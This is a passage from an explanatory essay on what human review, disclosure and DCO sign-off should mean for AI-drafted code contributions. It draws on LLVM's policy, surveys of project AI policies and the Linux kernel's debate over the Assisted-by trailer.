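# What Human Review Must Cover for AI-Drafted Code Contributions

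## How code contributions are reviewed and what AI drafting changes

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program before adding it. In open source software, anyone may copy the code and suggest changes, and a small group of people with authority over the project, the maintainers, accept or refuse them. Many maintainers are volunteers. A growing share of the changes they receive now comes from AI coding agents, which are programs that run on large language models (LLMs) and can read a project's files, write code, run the tests and submit the result. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite estimates that coding agent adoption on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, was close to 30% in early 2026, and 76% among new projects. A person usually still submits the agent's work and takes responsibility for it, but projects disagree about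 what that person must do before submitting it.

### One change from draft to merge

One example is the change by which LLVM adopted its rule on AI. LLVM is a set of components for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The change affected documentation rather than code, but it went through the same steps as a code change, and the record is public.

On 18 July 2025 Reid Kleckner, an LLVM developer, edited the project's developer policy and saved the edit as a commit, a recorded step in the history of the files. The core of a commit is its diff, a line-by-line record of the change that marks deleted lines with a minus sign and new lines with a plus sign. The commit, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026), deleted a line reading "Code must compile cleanly (no errors, no warnings) on at least one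 platform" and added one asking that code compile cleanly on all supported platforms. This is a much stricter condition to meet before review, though someone skimming the diff could mistake it for rewording. The whole commit added 132 lines and removed 50.

A diff is accompanied by a commit message, where the author explains the change in prose. In the message for his diff, Kleckner explained that better AI tools had lowered the skill needed to make a plausible contribution, and that nuisance contributions had become a burden. A commit message can end in trailers, which are labelled lines such as Signed-off-by or Assisted-by that people and programs can read.

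Kleckner also opened a pull request, a page where a contributor shows the diff, requests review and collects comments. In self-review, a careful contributor rereads the full change before asking anyone else to look. In second review, somebody else reads it, usually a maintainer. Reviewers can comment on particular lines. On 24 December, Pranav Kant (2025) commented on the draft's opening lines, suggesting that it add something on exceptions, like the section in the AI policy of QEMU, another open source project. The draft also kept changing while the pull request was open. A second commit in August removed the tougher line about platforms, a third made changes in response to feedback about nightly testing, and by mid-January the pull request held 17 commits.

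Kleckner closed it on 16 January 2026 under a new title, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (2026). The merged commit (the one added to LLVM's main code) changes three files and ends with two Co-authored-by trailers, which credit other people who contributed to the text.

Code review involves more than looking for bugs. A post from the CNCF, the foundation behind much cloud software, lists what people must do with every pull request, however it was produced: read it, understand it, judge its correctness, security and maintainability, usually ask questions about it, and get more than one person to look at it. Nelson, who wrote the AI policy for the Rust programming language's main repository, goes further in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). Nelson describes much of reviewing as deciding whether a change is a good idea at all, and calls the code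 "the smallest and in some ways least important part".

### What reviewers used to take for granted

This process rested on assumptions that rarely needed stating. Hora and colleagues name them: a patch has a human author who understands it, somebody can vouch for where it came from, and the contributor's effort justifies the reviewer's attention. The Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that contributors sign, makes the second assumption explicit. Writing code by hand more or less guaranteed all three. It is hard to write a working change to a compiler without learning something about the compiler, and writing the change generally takes longer than reading it.

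When an agent drafts the code, it is no longer obvious who the author is, and the answer affects whether a review counts as independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines this question using data on agents' pull requests. If the agent counts as the author, the person who prompted it is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common than it was for human-written changes. If the agent counts as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply for the same pull requests. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author, so a contributor who has read every line of an agent's diff has completed self-review, and the change still needs a second review.

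AI drafting makes it harder for reviewers to tell whether a contributor understands the code. A polished, well-tested pull request used to indicate that someone had put in time and understood the problem. Nelson explains that Rust's review habits developed under those conditions. Reviewers hesitated to close pull requests because each one was somebody's hard work, and they treated a first contribution as a request for mentoring. Now a polished pull request may come from someone who cannot explain it, or have no person behind it. Mistakes used to be informative too. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who could once see from a patch what had confused its author, but now finds that "these gaps are smeared by LLM".

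When a change is AI-written, reviewers seem to rely less on the submitter's description and more on what the code does when they run it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how 239 practitioners ranked eight review activities by the time each takes, with 1 for the most time. Working out the intent from the submitter's description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for human-written changes to 4.01 for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. These are self-reported ranks, so they cannot show that reviews take longer overall.

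Producing a code change now takes almost no effort, and this is a bigger shift than any increase in the work of reviewing one. Kyverno, a CNCF project, adopted its AI policy after maintainers watched 20 pull requests arrive in 15 minutes. Whoever sent them spent no longer on each than a reviewer would. Reviewing a single change may not have become much slower. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, a modest increase.

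### LLVM's rule and the argument for it

LLVM lets contributors use any tools they like, provided they "read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking other project members to review it. Contributors are fully accountable for the change, should be confident that it is worth a maintainer's time, and should be able to answer questions about it. In the proposal that led to the rule, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, Kleckner wrote that contributors should never find themselves saying "I don't know, an LLM did it". Alex, writing for LLVM's Project Council, announced in the same thread that the council had accepted the proposal and expected to refine it with experience.

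Kleckner's diff removes the older policy's sentence that only encouraged contributors to review generated code. The new wording also covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments, and it bans agents that act without a person's approval. The word "all" makes clear how much contributors must read, but the policy doesn't specify how closely they must read or what counts as a review, beyond strongly recommending that they write the pull request's description themselves.

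LLVM's reason for the rule is that unreviewed AI output leads to "extractive" contributions. The term comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, where a contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the benefit to the project's producers justifies. Similarly, under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend in time on it. But the policy also applies the word to any unreviewed LLM output sent to maintainers, and whether the sender reviewed a contribution doesn't determine whether it is worth the maintainers' time. A correct one-line fix for a crash is worth far more than the minute it takes to check, even if the sender never looked at it. Reviewing five thousand lines may take more time than they are worth, even if the sender studied them for a week.

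Getting from Eghbal's definition to the rule takes a longer argument. Maintainers' time is scarce, so a change that takes up more of it than the change is worth leaves the project worse off. Agents let people send many more such changes, but contributors who read the agent's output before submitting it will hold some of them back and make the others quicker to review.

Maintainers' time is clearly scarce. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026, and Baltes, Cheong and Treude point out in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) that Eghbal had documented under-resourced maintainers before AI assistants became widespread. Changes vary in how much of that time they take. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend either to merge at once or to go through repeated rounds of review and fail, so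 an average review time describes few of them.

The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers add to maintainers' burden, although they might yet make review time less scarce, which is perhaps the best hope for weakening the argument. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the 2025 launch of GitHub's Copilot reviewer as a natural experiment. Review of human contributions became more efficient, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge, and more of them kept arriving, so the burden on maintainers grew.

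A change that takes more effort than it is worth harms the project by definition, but its worth has to include future benefits. A participant in the LLVM forum thread *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* granted that working with newcomers is a net loss at first. Projects accept the loss because some newcomers become maintainers. LLVM's policy keeps this exception, and the case against unread AI output partly depends on it, because a contributor who pastes each review comment into a model and learns nothing is not being trained as a future maintainer.

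A pull request can have value apart from the quality of its code. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of its incoming pull requests now involve AI. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, treats each one as proof that a real user hit a real problem and as a starting point for the fix. For a seven-year-old library with one main maintainer, that value may well outweigh the work of tidying up the code. It matters less for a compiler with a long queue of pull requests. The LLVM project concedes that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the judgment to maintainers, who have to spend time on a change before they can decide it isn't worth their time. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* avoids this problem by having contributors find a willing reviewer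 before they write any code.

Agents have probably multiplied such changes. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories with over two million pull requests and issues. They used the earlier data to estimate how 2025 would have gone without widespread AI-assisted contribution, then compared that with what happened. Pull requests rose, merge rates fell, and the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% below the estimate. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025. Merge rates might also have fallen partly because tired reviewers closed more pull requests, even if the patches were no different. Still, the results match what maintainers on several projects describe.

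The argument depends most on the claim that it helps reviewers when contributors read the change before submitting it, and this claim has the least evidence. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted limited scope, a rationale that fit the project, checks beyond the automated tests, a contributor who responds, and someone to own the code after the merge. A contributor who has read the change is better placed to provide most of these. But the survey recorded only what reviewers say they want and did not measure how much time they save when they get it.

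One of the cases that set off LLVM's debate suggests that requiring contributors to read their AI-drafted code is not enough on its own. A newcomer's AI-drafted pull request drew more than 100 comments. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, the newcomer explained that they had edited the draft heavily and spent days planning and reviewing before uploading anything. They attributed the poor quality to having graduated less than three months before, with almost no experience of compilers. The contributor had read the code, but it still took a lot of work to review, because reading only catches the faults a reader can recognise. To address this, LLVM tells newcomers to start with changes small enough to understand fully, which seems right.

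### Did poor human patches do the same?

People wasted reviewers' time long before LLMs. Kleckner's example of an extractive contribution is a typo fix in a test case, the kind people send to pad their GitHub statistics. In the LLVM thread, one participant asked whether the project should also ban interns, since their first patches are poor too, and another asked whether it would ban a better code editor because it let people write faster. Yang, He and Zhou, in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), likewise see generative AI as worsening old problems of filtering and review capacity.

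According to LLVM's commit message, nuisance contributions were always an issue, but the project managed without a formal policy against them until LLMs came along. The best answer to the comparison with interns came from one of the most active reviewers on Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++. This reviewer wrote that weak human newcomers were fewer and learned quickly, that their mistakes often exposed a problem elsewhere in the code, and that they asked useful questions. The reviewer found none of this true of suspected AI users, and because the two groups are hard to tell apart, honest beginners were getting worse reviews as well. That is one person's experience, and a reviewer who only suspects AI use will misjudge some people. Still, the intern comparison leaves out the benefit of teaching an intern.

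The objection counts against the idea that AI-drafted code is a uniquely bad category, but it does not refute LLVM's rule, which does not depend on that idea. People who write a patch by hand have normally read it, so under the rule, users of agents must do what other contributors were already doing. The rule also has precedent. A participant in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* recalled that LLVM had long discouraged automated bulk changes without prior approval, even ones from a simple search-and-replace script.

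In the same discussion, one commenter objected that LLVM's rule excludes non-programmers who want to contribute with AI's help. It does, and the reply was that too much of the world's computing runs on LLVM's output for the project to relax the rule. De Icaza, who runs AI reviews from two companies before reading a patch line by line, takes a position somewhere in between. De Icaza wants contributors who understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it as human beings, but does not list having read every generated line as a requirement. De Icaza and LLVM therefore disagree about whether testing and discussion can replace the contributor's reading of the code.

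### What the written policies require

The September 2026 survey by Hora and colleagues covers requirements across many projects, not just LLVM. They began with the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were not copies of others, had at least 100 commits and had been active in 2026. They searched for dedicated files such as AI_POLICY.md, contribution guidelines that mention AI, and agent configuration files containing the word "policy", then discarded false matches by hand. That left 245 repositories. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including LLVM and the Linux kernel, for a total of 281 policies.

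The three authors each classified a third of the policies by hand. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of 180 labels, or 90%. That is decent, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance, which could be considerable on questions that many policies don't address.

| What the policy requires or allows | Policies | Share of 281 |
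|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires high human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires medium or low human involvement | 9 | 3.2% |
| Gives no guidance on human involvement | 83 | 29.5% |

The percentages are shares of the policies found, not of all projects. The search found a policy in only about 12% of the 2,000 popular repositories, so most open source projects still have no written rule. The figures also don't establish that projects are becoming more permissive. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, but it classed the rest as "discouraging" AI, while the newer study classes policies by whether they forbid it. Some of the rise to 83.3% could come from that change in categories.

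Hora and colleagues coded 67.3% of policies as requiring "high" involvement, which covers any policy that requires human review, understanding, testing "or similar involvement". The category includes both projects that want contributors to test their code and be ready to explain it, and LLVM, which wants them to read all of it. Since a rule to read every line would count as high, at most 67.3% of policies have one. The true share could be far lower, and the survey has no separate count.

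"Human in the loop" therefore does not specify what a contributor submitting an agent's diff must disclose about the AI's part (48.8% of the policies require some form of disclosure) or what they certify when they sign off. It also leaves open how much of the change they must read, whether a summary is enough for any of it, and how well they must understand code they did not write. Nor does it specify which of this work falls to the contributor and which to the maintainer.

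## What contributors must disclose about AI use

A disclosure is a contributor's statement that AI helped with a change, sometimes with details of what it did. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 137 (48.8%) require one. Some of the others ban AI and have little need for a disclosure rule, so the share among policies that permit AI could be higher, up to 59%. Projects also differ on what a disclosure should contain and where it should go, partly because they want the information for different reasons.

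### What projects want the information for

Many reviewers want to know about AI use so they can decide how closely to read a patch. In a July 2026 debate on the Linux kernel's mailing list, Laurent Pinchart wrote that the information helped reviewers decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, agreed. A yes or no is enough to alert a reviewer, but the extent of AI use is more helpful, because a machine-written locking scheme needs much more attention than a machine-translated commit message. Reviewers need this information when the patch arrives.

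A project might also want a record of where its code came from, for copyright reasons. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the kernel's direction, quotes the US Copyright Office's guidance that people who use AI in making a work may claim copyright in their own contributions to it. A yes-or-no answer about whether AI was used is almost no help in identifying those contributions. The contributor would have to identify which parts the model wrote, and the project would have to keep that record for as long as it used the code.

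Anyone compiling statistics on AI use needs every assisted change to carry a uniform, machine-readable label in the permanent history. Comparing models also requires the model's name and version, which are of little use to most reviewers.

| Purpose | What the contributor has to state | Where people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to review | What the AI did and how much, the prompts, the testing | In the submission |
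| Recording origin | Which parts the AI wrote | In a lasting record tied to the code |
| Gathering statistics | A uniform label, with the model's name if models are to be compared | In the commit history |

A project that wants disclosure only for review loses nothing by keeping it out of the commit history, so it can consistently require disclosure while banning AI attribution in commits. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" trailer. A participant in the kernel debate raised this policy for consideration and wanted AI use disclosed somewhere outside the commit history. The Python library Requests also requires AI co-author tags to be removed.

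### The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content

Kernel contributors email their changes as patches. A series of patches often opens with a cover letter, an introductory email that is not recorded in the commit history. Each patch's commit message, which kernel developers call a changelog, is recorded there.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when "a meaningful amount of content" in a contribution came from a tool and not from a person in the Signed-off-by chain (the people who signed the patch on its way into the kernel). They cover both AI and other tools. Examples include a function written by a chatbot, a file generated by a coding assistant and then cleaned up by a person, a changelog written by a tool, and a patch from Coccinelle, a program that rewrites C code according to a script. Contributors don't have to disclose spelling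 fixes, identifier completion, mechanical renaming or reformatting, but they should disclose when in doubt.

People can still disagree about what is meaningful. One participant in the July debate asked which levels of assistance should count, and listed several:

- having an LLM write the whole patch in one go
- having an LLM write it, then carefully reviewing every line
- exploring the design with an LLM, then writing the patch by hand
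- using an LLM to debug or reproduce a problem, then writing the fix by hand

The guidelines settle most of this list. The first two meet the threshold for disclosure because the model wrote the code. The last may meet it too, since contributors should note in the changelog when a tool found the problem that the patch fixes. But someone who takes the design from a model and types the code themselves seems to fall below the threshold. That is an odd gap if Nelson is right that much of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all.

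For contributions above the threshold, the guidelines list what a contributor can state: the tools used, the input given to them, the parts of the contribution they affected, and how the contributor tested the result. If most of the code came from a few prompts, the contributor should include them; after a longer session, a summary is enough. A reviewer can use the prompt to compare what the contributor asked for with what the agent produced. Maintainers can also respond by suggesting a better prompt instead of specific code changes, which is hard to do without seeing the original prompt.

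Maintainers may treat the patch like any other, ask for extra testing, ask how the model was trained, or ask the submitter to explain the code in more detail. They may also review it after human-written patches or reject it outright.

### The Assisted-by trailer

In July 2025, David Alan Gilbert (2025) proposed that kernel contributors disclose substantial AI-generated content in a Generated-by trailer that names the tool and its version. Gilbert also wanted the commit message to include the prompt where possible, so others could learn techniques that work.

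The kernel's developers settled on an Assisted-by trailer instead. The original version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, instructed contributors to name the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools they had used. The example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where sparse is a program that checks C code for errors. The stated purpose was to help "track the evolving role of AI in the development process", a statistical aim that explains why contributors were to include the model version.

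An addition to the kernel's instructions for submitting patches also set a second, lower threshold for disclosure. It required the trailer from anyone who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool" in creating a patch, with a warning that leaving it out might impede acceptance. A developer who asked a model for design advice and then wrote the code by hand could therefore have to include the trailer under these instructions, even though the other document would require no disclosure.

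On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner complained that the commit history had become free advertising for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from the model names. Brauner preferred to drop disclosure completely, arguing that few people outside the core contributors bothered with it and that it "brings in undefined legal status as well". The second reason reverses the copyright argument for disclosure, since a record of which code came from a model might help a project defend its licence or might give someone else a reason to attack it.

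The next day Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. Kroah-Hartman replied that the project should get people to follow the rule, that he did not care if contributors made up a model name, and that the purpose was to know that somebody had used an LLM, so as to review the patch accordingly. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes these answers in a reply supporting Kroah-Hartman.

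Stoakes also favoured keeping a trailer because asking about AI can offend a contributor who hasn't mentioned it, and a trailer avoids the need to ask. A trailer is easy to notice and search for, while prose can be vague or easy to miss. Even incomplete labels might help trace bugs and compare bug rates. Stoakes conceded that the trailer was far less useful without some indication of how much the model had written, and would have added one. Pinchart (2026) cared most about having the information at submission, slightly preferred to keep it out of the history, and strongly wanted to end the advertising.

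Other people in the discussion focused on how much AI was used. Brauner quoted someone's sample labels, which ranged from translating a commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", and replied that each subsystem (a part of the kernel with its own maintainers) could set whatever rule it needed. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already tried a middle course, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to have an agent add the notes itself. This would probably improve compliance, because contributors wouldn't have to remember to disclose, but they might also submit the disclosure without having read it.

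The kernel adopted the short form for a while. When Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated Brauner's patch on 22 July, the remaining concern was whether it had consensus. At least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by trailers from patches before applying them, and Corbet asked whether the new wording would be enough to stop that. By September the kernel's documentation required the form "Assisted-by: LLM". This addressed the complaint about advertising, but reviewers could learn from it only that an LLM had been involved in some way.

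### What the kernel asks for now

The short form lasted about three months. On 8 October some 30 kernel developers met in Prague for the annual Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the requirement. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or abandon it. Shuah Khan still found the trailer useful, but most attendees thought it was no longer needed.

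Sasha Levin posted the patch to remove the trailer the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the trailer in July, now supported removing it. Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters it, responded sarcastically about forbidding compilers and wrote that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools.

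This argument works against a ban but is weak against a disclosure rule, which doesn't stop anybody from using anything. Torvalds argued more broadly that developers should understand what they submit, and that their choice of tool is a poor guide to whether they do. That is probably true, but Pinchart and Kroah-Hartman had wanted the information to decide how to review a patch, and a reviewer can't directly observe whether a stranger understands the code either.

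The change had gone through by 26 October. *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, links to the commit in Torvalds's copy of the kernel and describes how the requirement was removed from the documentation and the program that checks patches for common mistakes. In early November the *AI Coding Assistants* page had no section on attribution.

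Kernel contributors still have a disclosure rule. The guidelines on tool-generated content, which Levin's patch did not change, ask them to "be transparent about the origin of content in cover letters and changelogs". Pinchart had pointed out in July that this request would still apply without the trailer. The summit's participants still wanted to know how people had made their patches, but saw no need for that information in the changelog and suggested the cover letter. The guidelines name both places, so a contributor who follows the summit's suggestion also follows the written rule.

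The rule has become less strict. The earlier version was that contributors "need" to add the trailer, and it came with a warning. The guidelines request transparency and list ways to provide it. Their explicit sanction, rejection of a patch series without detailed review, applies to people who submit what they cannot understand and defend.

The *AI Coding Assistants* page now also has a procedure for using AI to find and fix bugs. It requires the report to state explicitly if the assistant could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A reviewer can act on that information whether or not an AI was involved, so it is more useful than a model name and arguably more useful than the old trailer.

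LPAR objects on copyright grounds to the removal of the "Assisted-by: LLM" trailer. It argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel a model wrote, nobody can claim US copyright in the whole, and companies could then ignore the GPL, the licence that obliges them to share their changes when they distribute the kernel. The post acknowledges that the courts haven't settled the law. A more basic problem with the objection is that the trailer never identified which parts a model wrote. It marked a whole patch, whether the model had written all of it or only translated the message. The guidelines do ask contributors to identify the affected portions. A cover letter that lists them is a better record of origin than the trailer was, although anyone who needs it in ten years will have to search the mailing list archives.

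### Does disclosure help reviewers?

The case for disclosure is that reviewers have little time and can use it better if they know which patches a model wrote. The rankings in *Plausible Is Not Enough* suggest that reviewers do work differently when they know. Kroah-Hartman said in July that the trailer was already useful for many patches. Nobody in the kernel debate presented data on whether reviewers find more faults in labelled patches, so the case rests on such testimony. It also depends on contributors being honest.

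Most kernel contributors who used LLMs apparently didn't add the Assisted-by trailer. Linux Stans reports that LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, counted 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, excluding merges. Of these, 1,884 (10.2%) had the trailer. At the summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone who uses an LLM may not use it for every patch, and some uses are too small to count. The LWN figure may also understate how often contributors disclosed, since at least one maintainer had been deleting the trailers.

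Even so, a reviewer could learn little from a missing trailer. Suppose that AI assisted half of all patches and that nobody added the trailer falsely. Since 10.2% of patches had the trailer, 89.8% lacked it, including 39.8% that were AI-assisted. A missing trailer should therefore have lowered the reviewer's estimate of the chance of AI involvement from 50% to 44% (39.8/89.8), which is hardly a reason to read less carefully. If AI assisted 90% of patches, the estimate falls from 90% to 89%.

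Stoakes answered that some information is better than none, and that a rule can be worth having even if people often break it. This is right about the patches that had a trailer, because reviewers knew to look harder at them and could ask about the AI's part without accusing anyone. But the benefit is limited to contributors who were willing to disclose their AI use, and they are probably the ones reviewers had least reason to worry about. Torvalds had made a similar point in January, arguing that documentation would never fix AI slop because the people who send it don't label their patches.

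Participants disagreed about whether maintainers could enforce the rule. Kroah-Hartman proposed asking people who seemed to be hiding AI use, and if they lied, "that's on them". Another participant thought enforcement was impossible because people can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and nobody can prove otherwise. This participant believed that had already happened in the memory management subsystem. Mauro Carvalho Chehab thought bad AI-written patches are usually easy to identify from their descriptions, and that only the quality of the patch matters anyway. If Chehab is right, reviewers would need a label for plausible patches with subtle faults rather than for the worst patches. Contributors could also most easily deny using AI for those plausible patches.

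Contributors also have reasons not to disclose AI use. Under the kernel's guidelines, a maintainer may give a disclosed patch lower priority or refuse it unread, while an undisclosed patch of the same quality takes its normal place in the queue. Some contributors told nobody about their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed of it and worried that a mandatory trailer might scare people away from the tools. If disclosure mainly brings delay and suspicion, careful contributors are penalized for being honest, and reviewers end up giving their closest attention to some of the better patches. A project could avoid this by promising not to refuse or delay a patch just because its contributor disclosed AI use, but reviewers could then no longer use the information in some of the ways they want to.

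A ban makes this worse, because disclosing AI use means admitting to breaking the rules. Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, began discussing the question on 24 July 2026 as a general resolution, the procedure by which its members vote on policy. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) page soon listed three proposals. Proposal A, from Matthias Geiger and backed by eight other members, would expressly forbid contributions written "with the use or assistance of" LLMs or other generative AI tools. This covers far more than the kernel's "meaningful amount of content". It might apply even to someone who had asked a chatbot to check a paragraph, and that person would have good reason not to disclose having done so.

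Even if everyone complied, the label would lose much of its value as AI assistance became common. Reviewers can use it to pick out unusual patches when one in ten is AI-assisted, but when nine in ten are, reading labelled patches more carefully means reading almost everything more carefully, and the few unlabelled patches are the informative ones. Thomas Gleixner half-joked at the summit that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" trailer instead. Arnd Bergmann said it would be handy for deciding whom to spend time helping, though contributors who wanted that help would then have a reason to add the trailer falsely.

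AI reviewers make it even harder to tell when the label applies. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews kernel patches, and an arrangement to run several leading models on each patch. If a contributor writes a patch by hand and then revises it in response to the bot's comments, it isn't obvious whether that counts as LLM assistance. One participant in the July debate asked whether the project would have to label Sashiko as well, and concluded that what matters is what the LLM did.

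Details about the extent of AI use will stay informative after AI use has become normal, because patches will still differ in which parts a model wrote and how well anyone tested them. A few sentences in a cover letter can convey this and a uniform trailer mostly can't, so the cover letter seems the better place for disclosure. Without a trailer, projects would lose the statistics on labelled patches, but these were never very good. People who follow a disclosure rule are likely to be more careful than people who ignore it, so a bug rate calculated from labelled patches would probably make AI-assisted code look safer than it is.

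### Two disclosures for one change

Suppose an agent drafts a fix for a memory leak in a network driver, along with a test for it. The contributor could write this in the cover letter:

> Parts of this series may have been prepared with the help of AI tools.

A reviewer can do almost nothing with this. It would be equally true if the agent had written everything or had only corrected the spelling, and "may" leaves open whether there is anything to disclose. Here is an adequate disclosure of the same change:

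> Claude Code found this leak while I was looking into a failed suspend test. It wrote the fix and the new test. I wrote the changelogs and this letter. My prompt was "Find out what leaks memory when device setup fails partway, fix it and add a test." The test fails without the fix and passes with it on x86-64 and arm64, both in a virtual machine. I have not tried it on real hardware.

This disclosure covers everything on the kernel's list: the tool, the prompt, the affected portions and the testing. The reviewer knows that one agent wrote both the fix and the test, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of the driver. The reviewer also knows that someone with the hardware should try the fix.

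But the contributor could have written every sentence of the second version truthfully without opening the diff. The prompt comes from the session, the test results come from running a command, and the agent's closing message would list the files it had changed. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should explain how they tested the result. Antipov describes this more broadly, as a recommendation to explain how a person checked it. The *AI Coding Assistants* page makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. A contributor who has done so could add "I have read every changed line", but this would describe the contributor's own work rather than the AI's, and the kernel's list of disclosures does not include it.

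## What a contributor certifies by signing off

Contributors to the Linux kernel and many other projects sign a change by ending its commit message with a Signed-off-by trailer, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Nearly all of the DCO is about licensing, and signing off does not certify that the contributor has read the change or stands behind the code in every respect.

### The DCO, clause by clause

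The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes the certificate as a short affirmation that each developer makes when contributing code. It has one official text, which anyone may copy and nobody may change. The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* reproduces its four clauses. In paraphrase:

- **(a)** I created the contribution "in whole or in part", and I have the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file.
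- **(b)** The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of my knowledge, has a suitable open source licence, and that licence lets me submit the work with modifications.
- **(c)** Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave me the contribution directly, and I have not modified it.
- **(d)** I understand that the project and the contribution are public, and that the record of it, including my sign-off, will be kept indefinitely.

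A contributor must be able to certify clause (d) and one of the three clauses before it. The word "understand" appears only in clause (d), where it refers to the public record, not the code. No clause mentions reading, testing or quality.

Clause (c) makes this especially clear. Kernel patches often pass through several maintainers on their way to Linus Torvalds, and each adds a sign-off. The kernel's documentation describes the later signers as people who handled and transported the patch but didn't help develop it. A maintainer can truthfully certify clause (c) knowing only who sent the patch and that nobody has altered it since. When kernel developers discussed what their trailers meant in 2007, Jan Engelhardt suggested a definition of Signed-off-by which noted that a maintainer's sign-off did not currently imply an in-depth look.

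Suppose the contributor with the AI-drafted fix for a network driver wants to sign off on it. Clause (c) doesn't apply, because the code didn't come from a person who had certified it. Clause (a) applies if the contributor wrote part of the patch, but is debatable if they wrote only the prompt. Clause (b) covers the existing driver code, which has a known licence. The contributor still has to decide whether they have the right to submit the new lines, and they don't know which works the model learned from. Reading the diff would give them very little help with that decision, although it would do much to improve the patch.

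### Why only a person may sign

Git adds the Signed-off-by line to a commit when the user passes the `-s` option, and an agent could easily use that option on every commit. The Linux kernel documentation forbids agents from adding the line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. Its procedure for finding bugs with AI repeats the ban and adds that the assistant must never send anything itself.

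The documentation doesn't elaborate on the legal point, but the DCO's wording suggests the reason. The DCO is a first-person statement about legal rights, and the kernel project accepts it only from someone with a known identity. If the statement is false, the project needs a person it can hold responsible. An agent has no rights in the code to pass on, and the project can't hold it responsible.

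The Linux kernel's rules list human review and sign-off as separate duties, which suggests that the signature is not there to guarantee review. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The kernel documentation on tool-generated content also separates the two, with a reference to the DCO followed by an instruction that contributors make sure they understand their entire submission.

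Other organisations make the same division. OpenInfra, the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software, requires a human author who signs off under the DCO and also fully understands the work. In its guidance, the Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which supports open source software for film-making, treats signing and posting a pull request as a statement that the code follows the licensing and authorship rules. It asks in a separate sentence that the author be able to explain the submission.

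A kernel contributor who signs an agent's patch without reading it has broken the rule on reviewing AI-generated code, but has not necessarily made a false certification. Someone could also study every line of a patch and sign it without having the right to submit it.

### The kernel's trailers for review and testing

The kernel has other trailers for people who have examined a patch, and they distinguish between kinds of examination that "human review" lumps together.

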